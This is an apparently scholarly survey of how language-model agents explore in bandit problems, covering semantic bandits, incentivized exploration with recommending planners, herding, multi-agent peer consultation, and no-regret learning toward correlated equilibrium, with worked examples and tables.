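Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, mostly over 100 rounds. In the harder of their two problems, the best of five arms paid 1 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Five two-way choices gave 32 prompt designs:

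- the arms were buttons to press or adverts to show
- the prompt was neutral or suggested balancing exploration and exploitation
- the history was a raw list of rounds or a summary with each arm's count and average
- the model named one arm or gave a probability for each
- the model answered directly or reasoned first

With 10 or 20 runs per design, rewards were too noisy to separate good agents from bad ones, so the researchers counted suffix failures, which are runs in which the agent never chooses the best arm after a given round. In a longer test of 500 rounds, GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs, much like the greedy algorithm. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, by continuing to choose all arms about equally often.

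The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with the hint to explore, the summarised history, and reasoning before each answer. Over 200 rounds, it had very few suffix failures and earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling. The same prompt failed without the summary. These models are now old, but suffix failures remain a standard measure. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration without training, counts the runs that never choose the best arm in the second half.

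### Reading the history and acting on it

An agent can miss the best arm because it misreads its history or because it doesn't explore. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested the two abilities separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, cited here in a version that includes GPT-5.2. In the simplest exploitation task, a model saw past rewards for five arms and had to name the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly, and worse as the history got longer, while GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. So part of the failure in 2024 was bad arithmetic, which newer models no longer show, at least in simple problems.

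In contextual bandits, which are harder, the agent sees information before each choice, such as a user's age, and the best arm depends on it. Harris and Slivkins tested LLMs on numerical tasks and on a text-based task with non-linear rewards. In the text-based task, a linear regression found the best arm about 70% of the time, and every LLM set-up they tried, including GPT-5.2, did clearly worse.

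Better reading doesn't make a model explore, because a model that always finds and acts on the highest average is the greedy agent from the advert example, with the same linear regret. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Google's open Gemma 2 models. With 10 arms and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65% of the arms on average, even when they reasoned first. With 20 arms, the largest models tried only 45%. They mostly stopped trying new arms after about 10 rounds.

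When one action appeared many times in its history, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, repeated that action 96% of the time, regardless of what it had earned. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time but was still greedy. Schmied and colleagues also found that the models reasoned correctly in 87% of cases, but chose the greedy action in 64% of those cases.

They then finetuned the models with reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning, using the rewards from the bandit. The finetuned models explored more and acted on their reasoning more often, but their exploration remained suboptimal.

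Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found early commitment in newer models too. Most of the paper is about groups of agents, but the first experiment has a single learner, which hands arithmetic questions to one of two helpers. The helpers answer correctly 60% and 50% of the time, the same rates as the adverts. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model each played 30 runs of 50 rounds and were given a summary of each helper's record. In many runs they chose the same helper almost every time, and often it was the worse one. Their mistake was to stop checking the other helper, which UCB did not do in the same test. Picking the worse helper isn't a mistake in itself, because 50 rounds are too few to tell the two apart reliably.

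None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know whether those models still stop exploring early. The evidence up to GPT-5 shows that a model can become much better at reading its history without becoming a good explorer.

### Semantic bandits

A bandit problem is formally defined by its arms, their reward distributions and the number of rounds. The definition doesn't include names for the arms, and UCB makes the same choices whatever they are called. An LLM reads the names, and its training has given it expectations about what they mean.

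Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, measured how much this matters. Their main problem has three arms that pay 75, 50 and 25 in every round, with no randomness, and lasts 10 rounds. One trial of each arm reveals everything. The arms were options in a bandit problem, fields on a farm, or clothes to recommend to a customer. The researchers used four kinds of name:

- random strings such as "f4tjo5"
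- ranks such as "Highest Reward"
- words of praise or criticism such as "excellent" and "awful"
- descriptions that call on general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert"

The best arm had the best-sounding name in the helpful version, but swapped names with the worst arm in the misleading version. The table gives regret in the clothing task as a share of the maximum, averaged over 10 runs, first for the helpful version and then for the misleading one.

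| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| General knowledge | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Praise or criticism | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

UCB scores 0.15 in every row, which is what it loses by trying each arm once before staying with the best. With helpful names, an LLM can do better by going straight to the best arm. With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst arm in every round of every run. With random strings as names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB, so both can explore a problem this small when the names are uninformative. OLMo explored little even with random strings.

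Gemini's good results partly reflect how easy the task was. With five arms and misleading ranks, its regret in the plain bandit problem rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three arms on average. Gemini could also reason at any length, while Qwen and OLMo had a limit of 150 tokens, so the table doesn't show how much of Gemini's advantage comes from the model itself.

In one run, the names of the options influenced Gemini's choices. The customer lived in a cold climate. The model had found that a flannel shirt gave a reward of 25 and a mid-weight T-shirt gave 50, but it had not tried the tank top, which would have given 75. It reasoned that it should balance exploration and exploitation, then dismissed the tank top as "objectively the worst choice". In the next round it went back to the flannel shirt because flannel suits cold weather, although the shirt had given 25 both times.

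Some pessimism about the tank top was reasonable. With four rounds left, one trial would have lost 25 if the tank top yielded as little as flannel, and gained 25 in each of the four rounds if it yielded 75. The trial was worth making if the model assigned the good outcome a probability of at least 20%. A Bayesian learner can encode the same pessimism in its prior, but Thompson sampling would still test the tank top occasionally unless the prior ruled out the good outcome. A strong expectation is harmful when combined with greedy choice, because the model never collects the evidence that could correct that expectation.

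The sign of the rewards also mattered. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, which made the arms' rewards −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't affect UCB, which compares arms only with each other. But with misleading ranks in the clothing task, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38. In a separate test, the researchers made the models start with the best-sounding arm and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was below zero. The models seem to treat a negative reward as a sign of failure and a positive one as good enough, even when another arm gives three times as much.

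In the clothing task with misleading ranks, a warning in the prompt that names may mislead lowered Qwen's regret only from 0.90 to 0.78. When the prompt also told the model to explore, regret fell to 0.19. With helpful names, however, the same two instructions raised Qwen's regret from 0.01 to 0.17, because the model ran trials it didn't need. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has to know in advance whether the names are reliable.

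### Repairs and the regret bound

The simplest fix is to put each arm's count and average reward in the prompt. In a stochastic bandit, this summary loses nothing important, since UCB needs only those numbers. Summaries have a different effect when an adversary sets the rewards, as the section on no-regret learning explains. But a summary doesn't make the model explore. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a summary, it still committed to an arm early.

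*EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared summaries with stronger help. One version added UCB's two terms to the prompt, so the model only had to add them for each option and choose the option with the highest total. Another finetuned the model to imitate UCB's choices (distillation). The table shows how often each version of Gemini 1.5 Flash earned significantly more than the other agents in the study.

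| Version | Simple bandits | Contextual bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Counts and averages | 34.8% | not tested |
| UCB's terms in the prompt | 32.2% | 46.4% |
| Best finetuned version | 65.6% | 89.3% |
| UCB itself, or its contextual version | 90.6% | 96.4% |

In simple bandits, giving the model UCB's terms helped no more than giving it counts and averages. The model would have matched UCB if it had reliably added the two terms for each arm and chosen the arm with the highest total. Finetuning helped far more, and training on easy problems with 5 arms also improved results on hard problems with 20.

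Nie and colleagues also fitted a curve to each agent's regret, with one part that grows like a power of log T and a linear part, βT. The finetuned Flash model had almost no linear part, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro came close when given a summary or UCB's terms. But a fit over at most 1,000 rounds can't rule out a small β. Suppose a distilled model copies UCB perfectly except that it shows the worse advert by mistake in 1% of rounds. This adds only 1 to its regret over 1,000 rounds, too little to detect in an experiment of this size, but it adds 1,000 over a million rounds. To keep the logarithmic bound, the model's mistakes must become rarer over time, and imitation training doesn't guarantee this.

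Letting a bandit algorithm choose the arm does restore a regret bound. UCB's proof depends on how the arms are chosen and how the rewards arise, so it still applies when an LLM handles everything else, provided the LLM reports the rewards correctly and can't overrule the choice. Choi and colleagues did this with LinUCB, a contextual version of UCB that assumes rewards are linear in a list of features. Under that assumption, they prove that expected regret grows no faster than √T log T. This bound grows faster than log T, but it still implies that expected regret per round goes to zero. When they instead gave an LLM the same features and told it to balance exploration and exploitation, it often did worse than random choice.

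The guarantee weakens if the LLM decides what to compute, because it may not choose the right algorithm even when it can run it. In Harris and Slivkins's experiments, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-5.2 on a linear contextual task when it could write and run its own code, but GPT-4o with the same tool did worse than every other set-up on the text-based task.

In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) use a fixed rule to choose arms but take its inputs from an LLM. They ask the LLM several times to predict each arm's reward, then choose the arm with the highest average prediction plus a bonus for how much the predictions vary. On a movie task whose rewards came from features of the text, one version had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. When rewards were a linear function of numerical features, LinUCB had the lower regret, 36.6 compared with 65.7. The method has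 no regret bound like UCB's, because the LLM's predictions can agree and still be wrong. If the LLM predicts the same low reward for a tank top in cold weather every time, the bonus is zero and the rule never tries it.

An LLM can also use what it knows to draw up the list of arms. Harris and Slivkins asked models to suggest a few candidates from a very large set of actions, such as possible titles for a paper, which a standard bandit algorithm could choose between. The suggestions were much better than those of simpler methods. UCB's bound is then relative to the best candidate on the list. If the best advert on the list sells 55% of the time and the model left out one that would sell 60%, the shop loses 0.05 sales per round however well the algorithm explores.

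## Exploration by many agents and the design of recommendations

An agent that plays a bandit alone gives up some immediate reward when it explores and later benefits from what it learned. When many agents choose once each, the one that explores still gives up that reward, but most of the benefit goes to later agents. A group can therefore explore too little even if each member reasons perfectly. Theorists have worked out how a planner can correct this by controlling what each agent knows.

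### Why self-interested agents explore too little

Suppose agents arrive one at a time, choose one of two actions and leave. An action's payoff is the same for every agent, so a single trial reveals it. Action 1's payoff is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Action 2's payoff is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so its prior mean (the average payoff an agent expects before seeing any results) is 0.4.

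The first agent takes action 1 because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for action 2. Suppose all later agents see the results. The second agent tries action 2 if action 1 yielded 0.2. If action 1 yielded 0.8, the second agent and everyone after it repeat action 1, even though there is a 40% chance that action 2 yields 1. Trying action 2 would lower the second agent's expected reward by 0.4 and raise each later agent's by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The trial would therefore benefit the group if more than five agents follow, but no self-interested agent will make it.

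The group behaves like the greedy agent with the two adverts. But here no agent makes a mistake, so more capable agents would do no better.

### Recommendations that agents have reason to follow

Kremer, Mansour and Perry proposed a remedy in 2014. A planner, such as a review site or a navigation app, sees all past results and privately recommends an action to each agent. It can't pay the agents or force them. The agents know the planner's rule and their own place in the queue, but not the earlier results. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, extended the idea to random rewards and more than two actions. They call the planner's rule Bayesian incentive-compatible if, for every round t and all actions i and j,

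$$E[\mu_i\mid I_t=i,\;\mathcal{E}_{t-1}]\;\ge\;E[\mu_j\mid I_t=i,\;\mathcal{E}_{t-1}],$$

where μ is an action's mean reward, Iₜ is the recommendation in round t, and 𝓔ₜ₋₁ is the event that all earlier agents followed theirs. So an agent that hears "take action i", and works out what this implies about the planner's information, must find no other action better.

In the example, the planner learns action 1's value from the first agent. It recommends action 2 to the second agent whenever action 1 paid 0.2. When action 1 paid 0.8, it recommends action 2 with probability p and action 1 otherwise. An agent that hears "action 2" doesn't know which case it is in. Weighted by how likely each case is, its expected gain from obeying is

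$$\tfrac12(0.4-0.2)+\tfrac12\,p\,(0.4-0.8)=0.1-0.2p.$$

This is at least zero only if p is at most 0.5. At p = 0.5, an agent that hears "action 2" concludes that action 1 paid 0.2 with probability 2/3. It values action 1 at 0.4, the same as action 2, and the theory assumes that it follows the recommendation when indifferent. An agent that hears "action 1" knows that action 1 paid 0.8, so it prefers that action.

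With p = 0.5, the planner can finish exploring with the third agent. It recommends the better action if it knows both values, and action 2 if nobody has tried it yet. The third agent obeys because its expected gain from doing so is positive. The cases where the planner already knows that action 2 yields 1 add 0.18 to that gain, and the case where the agent is used to test action 2 subtracts 0.1. From the fourth agent on, every agent gets the better action and receives 0.70 on average, compared with 0.66 when all results are public.

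The second agent earns 0.5 on average under this rule, the same as it would with no information. Sellke (2023) notes in *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* that any incentive-compatible rule gives every agent at least what it would earn with no information. If results were public, the second agent would earn 0.6 on average, so withholding information to get it to explore lowers its average earnings by 0.1.

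Mansour and colleagues' general method hides one exploring agent among many exploiting ones. After some initial trials of action 1, the planner divides later agents into groups of L. In each group, one agent chosen at random gets a recommendation to take action 2, and the others get a recommendation to take whichever action looks best so far. With two actions, the rule is incentive-compatible if L is at least

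$$1+\frac{\mu_1^0-\mu_2^0}{E[Y\mid Y>0]\,\Pr(Y>0)},$$

where μ₁⁰ and μ₂⁰ are the prior means and Y is the expected advantage of action 2 after the initial trials. (L must also be at least the number of initial trials behind Y.) In the example, the prior means differ by 0.1, and Y is 0.2 with probability 1/2, so L must be at least 2. When action 1 paid 0.8, each agent then has a 1/L = 0.5 chance of exploring, which matches the limit on p.

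With suitable priors, the planner's regret grows no faster than that of ordinary bandit algorithms, apart from an additive constant that depends on the prior. This constant can be very large if the agents are hard to persuade, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of actions. Sellke describes a simpler method. Once the planner has collected enough initial samples, Thompson sampling satisfies the condition without any changes. But he gives an example in which the number of rounds needed to collect those samples through recommendations alone grows exponentially with the number of features that describe an action. The planner could instead pay agents for the initial samples.

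Some priors make exploration impossible. Suppose the reward from action 2 equals the reward from action 1 plus an independent amount that averages −0.1. Trials of action 1 then provide no information about which action is better, so the planner never learns anything that could make action 2 attractive.

### Language models as the agents

The limit on p depends on what the agent expects of action 2. If its prior mean for action 2 is m, the same calculation gives

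$$p\le\frac{m-0.2}{0.8-m}.$$

| Agent's prior mean for action 2 | Highest p | Smallest group with one explorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | none |

If an LLM agent's prior mean for action 2 is 0.2, the planner can't use the agent to explore when action 1 yielded 0.8. Overestimating the prior mean can reduce exploration. Suppose the planner assumes 0.4 and sets p = 0.5, but the agent's prior mean is 0.3. When the planner recommends action 2, the agent estimates action 1's payoff at 0.4 and takes action 1 instead. It does so even when action 1 yielded 0.2, although it would have tried action 2 if that result had been public. A planner that is unsure of the prior should therefore choose a low p.

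The standard theory assumes that the planner and the agents share a known prior. This is doubtful for LLM agents, since even the names of the actions can shift a model's expectations. A version of Mansour and colleagues' method needs only limited knowledge of the prior and allows agents' priors to differ within limits. A planner could also measure the prior by raising p until the agent stops complying. For instance, an agent that stops at p = 0.2 has a prior mean of 0.3. But this inference holds only if the agent updates its beliefs correctly and cares about its own payoff.

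*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how one model, EXAONE Deep 32B, updates its beliefs. The model played buyers deciding whether to buy a new car that was either good or bad. It started from a given belief, received a message of known reliability and reported a new belief. Compared with Bayes' rule, it reacted too little to messages that agreed with its belief and too much to messages that contradicted it. Its decisions were consistent with the beliefs it reported, as it mostly bought when it put the chance of a good car above 50% and refused otherwise.

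In the worked example, a recommendation of action 2 contradicts the agent's initial preference for action 1. If an LLM agent overreacts in the same way, it will obey at values of p above 0.5, because it will infer from the recommendation that action 1 is worse than the evidence supports. An agent that doesn't update at all would keep valuing action 1 at 0.5 and never obey. The car experiment used messages about quality, not recommendations from a planner with a known rule, so it only suggests which error is more likely.

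Self-interest is the most doubtful assumption, because developers train LLMs to follow instructions. A model may take action 2 only because the prompt recommends it. Its behavior would match the theory's prediction, but the agent would lose its protection, because the planner would no longer have to make the recommendation worth following. The planner could then set p = 1 and explore with the second agent every time. At p = 1 the recommendation carries no information, and whoever the agent works for gets 0.4 on average instead of the 0.5 the agent could earn by ignoring it.

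Trained obedience is more dangerous if the planner has interests of its own. Mansour and colleagues mention a vendor that prefers to recommend expensive products. If customers are self-interested, the incentive condition ensures that following the vendor's recommendations leaves them no worse off on average than choosing by their own prior, but nothing limits the harm to agents that simply obey.

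Two tests together can detect such obedience. In the first, p = 1 and the agent's prompt states the rule. An agent that still follows the recommendation either values action 2 at 0.5 or more or isn't maximising its own payoff. In the second, the same agent gets no recommendation. If it picks action 1, its prior mean for action 2 can't be above 0.5, so it followed the recommendation in the first test either out of obedience or because it failed to understand the rule. The result may depend on where the recommendation appears, since a model may treat a line in its system prompt as an order and the same line in a search result as advice.

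### Theory without a shared prior

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, July 2026) presents a theory that drops the single shared prior. It points out that Bayesian reasoning can fail even when everyone starts from the same prior. If earlier agents had private information or broke ties arbitrarily, a later agent has no way to assign probabilities to what they did, so it can't work out what a recommendation implies. The same problem arises for LLM agents whose prompts differ in ways that other agents can't see.

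In their model, agents consider a set of priors possible and may choose any undominated action. An action is dominated if another is at least as good in every scenario the agent considers possible and strictly better in at least one. Suppose an agent in the worked example thinks action 2's mean could be 0.3 or 0.4, and the planner uses p = 0.3. After hearing "action 2", the agent values action 1 at about 0.34. Action 2 is better under one prior and worse under the other, so neither action is dominated and the agent may choose either. To be certain that the agent tries action 2, the planner must set p below 0.2, the limit for the more pessimistic prior.

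Chakarov and colleagues distinguish obedience, where agents follow any recommendation that is undominated, from autonomy, where they may take any undominated action. Neither behavior always makes exploration easier. In one example, action 1's payoff is uniform between 0 and 1, action 2's mean payoff is 0.4, and each agent has a 50% chance of privately seeing the full history. If action 1's payoff turns out to be above 0.4, an agent that saw this will reject any recommendation of action 2. A planner restricted to recommendations that every agent would accept then never tries action 2, and its regret grows linearly. A planner that may send messages that some agents reject can keep recommending action 2 until an uninformed agent tries it. If every agent sees the history, no message can get action 2 tried.

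In another example, instruction-following makes exploration possible where no message would persuade an autonomous agent. One of actions 1 and 2 yields 0 and the other 0.5, and the agents have no probabilities for which is which. Action 3 yields 0.25 or 0.55 with equal chance. Whatever messages the planner sends, always taking action 3 is undominated, so autonomous agents may take it forever even if it yields only 0.25. If the agents were obedient, the planner could have them test another action and find the best one.

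Chakarov and colleagues prove that a planner who can succeed with agents that avoid every dominated action may fail if the agents have slight inertia, meaning that they ignore improvements smaller than some ε. In their example, the group can stay with an action of middling value and never learn that the other action gives twice the reward. The planner's guarantee can therefore fail even with a language model that is almost a perfect maximiser.

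### Herding and planners that control information

Agents can also fail to learn when they see each other's choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose each buyer in the car example receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and good and bad cars are equally likely. If the first two buyers both buy, a third Bayesian buyer concludes that both had good signals and puts the chance of a good car at about 84%. After a bad signal of its own, it would still put the chance at 70%, so it buys regardless. Later buyers therefore learn nothing from its choice, and each is in the same position. Economists call this herding, or an information cascade. With these numbers, the group settles on the wrong choice about 16% of the time.

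Arghal and colleagues add a planner that can pay to make each buyer's signal more reliable. The planner doesn't know whether the car is good. If it wants buyers to choose correctly, its best policy is to spend heavily when opinion is evenly divided, provided perfect signals aren't too expensive, and to spend nothing when opinion is already strong. In between, it buys just enough reliability for the buyer's choice to depend on the signal. A biased planner that wants everyone to buy sometimes makes signals less reliable once opinion leans towards buying, so that buyers ignore them and follow the prevailing opinion.

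LLMs then served as both planner and buyers. The LLM buyers needed stronger public opinion than Bayesian buyers before they ignored their own signals, as expected from their overreaction to contrary messages. This delays wrong cascades but also makes correct beliefs slower to settle. When the car was bad and a well-meaning planner used the theoretically optimal policy, Bayesian buyers quickly became sure the car was bad, while the LLM buyers' opinion moved more slowly.

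The LLM planner's choices were within 10% of the theoretical optimum for most levels of public opinion. Biased planners could not lie or select facts, but when the car was bad, they still reduced the buyers' welfare by 40% to 50% in both the theory and the LLM simulations. The policy that is optimal for Bayesian buyers performed worse with LLM buyers. The LLM planner adjusted its spending more gradually, which Arghal and colleagues interpret as adaptation to the buyers' biases. They also mention that LLMs tend to avoid extreme numbers, which could produce some of the same pattern.

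### Whether language-model agents explore one another

LLM agents in a group often have to learn how good the other agents are. Choi and colleagues, who found early commitment to one helper in their single-learner test, also studied groups in which every agent answers a question, picks a peer to consult and revises its answer. Each agent benefits from what it learns about its peers, so free-riding can't explain a lack of exploration in these groups.

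In one group, GPT-5 and three small models answered graduate-level science questions over three rounds each. The prompt told them to balance exploration and exploitation. GPT-5 consulted the same small Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions. Choi and colleagues call this an arbitrary early favourite, but the Qwen model was initially the most accurate of the three, at 35%, compared with 28% for Llama and 10% for Mistral. The choice became a problem later, when Mistral's accuracy rose to 46% and the Qwen model's fell to 24%, because an agent that has stopped consulting its other peers can't notice such a change.

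Letting a bandit algorithm choose the peers raised the group's accuracy. In the second half of the questions, after the algorithm had stopped learning, final accuracy averaged 58%, compared with 46% when the models chose for themselves and 44% with random choices. The algorithm learned from scores based on the correct answers, which are often unavailable in practice. But what it learned on one set of questions also helped on another set without new scores.

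Another test used a small Qwen model to distinguish not knowing how to explore from not being able to calculate. The model repeatedly chose between two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. The table shows how often it chose the worse helper in most of the last ten rounds, and its total regret as reported by Choi and colleagues.

| Who applies the UCB rule | Stuck with the worse helper | Regret |
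|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the model just chooses | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| The model, given the formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| A calculator; the model sees the scores and chooses | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.0% | 9.8 |

The model could follow the scores but often failed to compute them. This suggests that a planner should give LLM agents the scores instead of a rule for calculating them.

Exploration matters less when the agents are alike. In a group of GPT-5, GPT-4 and two smaller GPT-5.4 models, the algorithm had about the same regret as the models' own choices, though its final accuracy was somewhat higher (77% compared with 72%). With five copies of one model, the algorithm had little advantage in regret, because there was no better peer to find.

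### Populations that change

Most multi-agent bandit theory assumes a fixed set of agents that share information and try to find the action with the highest total reward. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) lets agents arrive and leave, and lets the same action give different agents different rewards. The best action can then change as the group changes, even if each agent's rewards stay the same. Suppose ten agents get a reward of 0.6 from action A and 0.4 from action B, and eight others get the reverse. A is better for the group, by 9.2 to 8.8. If three more agents of the second kind arrive, B is better, by 10.6 to 10.4.

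Xu therefore measures regret against the best action for the agents present in each round. Newcomers bring their own estimates of the rewards, and the pre-training error is the largest mistake in those estimates. If an algorithm combines these estimates with later observations, its regret consists of the newcomers' accumulated pre-training errors and the regret incurred while learning about them after they arrive. On hard problems, no algorithm can avoid either part. If one action stays clearly best despite changes in membership, regret stops growing once the algorithm has identified it. Similarity between agents also reduces regret, because observing one agent provides information about another.

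Xu suggests that the idea of pre-training error could help extend the theory to LLM agents. One could measure this error by asking a new agent to predict rewards before it acts and comparing its predictions with later results. But all agents in Xu's model take the action that the shared algorithm selects, so the bounds don't cover new agents that would rather let others explore.

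## No-regret learning and correlated equilibrium

In a game, an action's past payoffs may not predict its future ones as reliably as they do in a bandit problem with fixed average rewards, because payoffs also depend on other players, who may be learning too or trying to mislead. A no-regret learner therefore has to do well against any sequence of payoffs, even one chosen by an opponent who fully knows the learner's rule. Simple algorithms do this, and when every player uses one, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

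### Multiplicative weights

Suppose a shopkeeper chooses between adverts A and B each day and learns in the evening what each would have earned. Under one obvious rule, follow the leader, the shopkeeper picks the advert with the higher total so far, or A if the totals are tied. Suppose also that B pays 1 and A pays 0 on odd days, and the reverse on even days. The shopkeeper picks A on day 1 and earns nothing. B is then ahead, so the shopkeeper picks B on day 2, when only A pays. The totals are tied again and the pattern repeats. The shopkeeper never earns anything, while either advert alone would have paid every other day, so the regret stays at about 0.5 per day.

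Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves that a no-regret learner has to randomise. If an agent's rule is deterministic, an opponent who can predict its choice can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The agent's total payoff is then 0, although some fixed action would have had a payoff of 1 in at least half of the rounds. An LLM agent that names a single action and always gives the same answer to the same prompt therefore can't be a no-regret learner, however capable it is.

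The standard algorithm that works is multiplicative weights, the weight-keeping procedure sketched in the first section. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, it has three steps:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, multiply each action's weight by (1 + ε)ᵘ, where u is what the action earned or would have earned and ε is a small number called the learning rate.

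With ε = 0.1, the shop shows each advert with probability 1/2 on day 1. B pays, so its weight rises to 1.1, and on day 2 the shop shows A with probability 1/2.1, or 47.6%. A pays that day, so the weights are equal again. The shop earns 0.488 per day on average, so its regret is only 0.012 per day.

The regret bound follows from the sum of the weights. Let G be the algorithm's expected total payoff and G* the total of the best fixed action. The sum starts at k. In a round where the algorithm expects to earn g, the sum grows by a factor of at most 1 + εg, which is at most e^{εg}, so it ends at no more than k·e^{εG}. But it also ends at no less than the weight of the best action, (1 + ε)^{G*}. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + ε) ≥ ε − ε², gives

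$$G\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,G^*-\frac{\ln k}{\varepsilon}.$$

Since G* is at most T, setting ε = √(ln k / T) keeps the expected regret per round below

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

For two actions and 500 rounds this is about 0.074. Nothing in the argument depends on where the payoffs come from.

No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor against an adversary, but players can do better if they all run a suitable algorithm. *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games* (2025) describes a variant of multiplicative weights that gives extra weight to recent rounds. If every player runs it, each player's total regret grows only as a power of log T. Copies of one LLM don't get this benefit just by being alike, because the proof applies to that algorithm.

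If the shop sees only the payoff of the advert it showed, it faces an adversarial bandit problem. The Exp3 algorithm handles this by estimating the payoff of every advert. It divides the observed payoff by the probability of showing that advert, records 0 for every other advert, and passes these numbers to multiplicative weights. For example, if the shop shows an advert 10% of the time and its payoff is 1, the algorithm records 10 when the advert is shown and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true payoff of 1. Some random exploration keeps the probabilities from getting too small. The regret per round is then at most 2.63√(k ln k / T).

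Free text is a harder obstacle. If an action is any message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound for multiplicative weights still falls to 0.1 after about 430,000 rounds, but no computer could store a weight for every message. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a similar problem for fictitious play, in which a player responds to how often its opponent has used each action. An opponent that writes free text hardly ever repeats a message exactly, so these counts are of little use. The experiments below avoid the problem by giving LLM agents a short list of actions.

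### From low regret to equilibrium

The empirical distribution of play records how often each combination of actions occurred. Suppose two players have played (a₁, b₁), …, (a_T, b_T), and the first player's regret is at most r per round. By the definition of regret, for every fixed action a′,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a',b_t)-r.$$

Suppose a mediator picks one of the T rounds at random and tells each player its own action from that round. The left side is the first player's expected payoff from following the mediator, and the sum on the right is its expected payoff from committing to a′ before hearing from the mediator. So a player with regret of at most r can gain at most r by committing to a fixed action. If every player's regret per round goes to zero, the empirical distribution approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

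A correlated equilibrium also has to withstand a player who hears its recommendation and then reconsiders. The matching measure is swap regret, which compares the player's record with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another:

$$\max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(f(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\bigr],$$

where f assigns a replacement to every action. One such rule is "wherever I played paper, play rock instead". If no replacement rule would have raised the player's average payoff, then a player who hears "paper" from the mediator has no reason to play anything else, and the same holds for every other recommendation. When swap regret per round goes to zero for all players, the empirical distribution therefore approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

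Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to build a no-swap-regret learner from ordinary no-regret learners. Their algorithm runs one learner for each action, and each learner limits the regret from the rounds in which the algorithm plays its action. Hartline shows that if these learners use multiplicative weights, the swap regret is at most 2k√(ln k / T) per round, where k is the number of actions and T the number of rounds.

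The game of Chicken shows what a correlated equilibrium can achieve. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3. If A hears "swerve", B is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so A expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from swerving and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from going straight. If A hears "go straight", B will swerve, so A gets 7 from going straight and 6 from swerving. So A obeys in both cases, as does B, and each driver earns 5 on average. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where the drivers randomise independently, each swerves with probability 2/3 and earns only 4.67, because they crash one time in nine.

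With only two actions, a player who commits to always going straight changes only the rounds in which it swerved, so the conditions for correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium are the same. With three actions they can differ, as in Hartline's version of rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss scores -1, and a tie scores -6 for both players. If the mediator picks (scissors, paper) or (paper, scissors) with equal probability, a player who follows it scores 0 on average. No fixed action scores more, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that the opponent will play scissors and would do better with rock. A player can therefore have low regret of the ordinary kind and still repeat the same mistake whenever it plays a particular action.

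The theorem does not extend to Nash equilibrium because, under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm, including a simple learning rule, can find a Nash equilibrium quickly in every two-player game.

### Cycles and the choice of equilibrium

The theorem describes how often each outcome occurs over the whole record of play, and play itself may never settle. If two players in Hartline's game take turns best-responding to each other's last move, they cycle forever through the six outcomes that aren't ties. The frequencies approach a correlated equilibrium in which each of these outcomes has probability 1/6, but a player can't use this to predict its opponent's next move.

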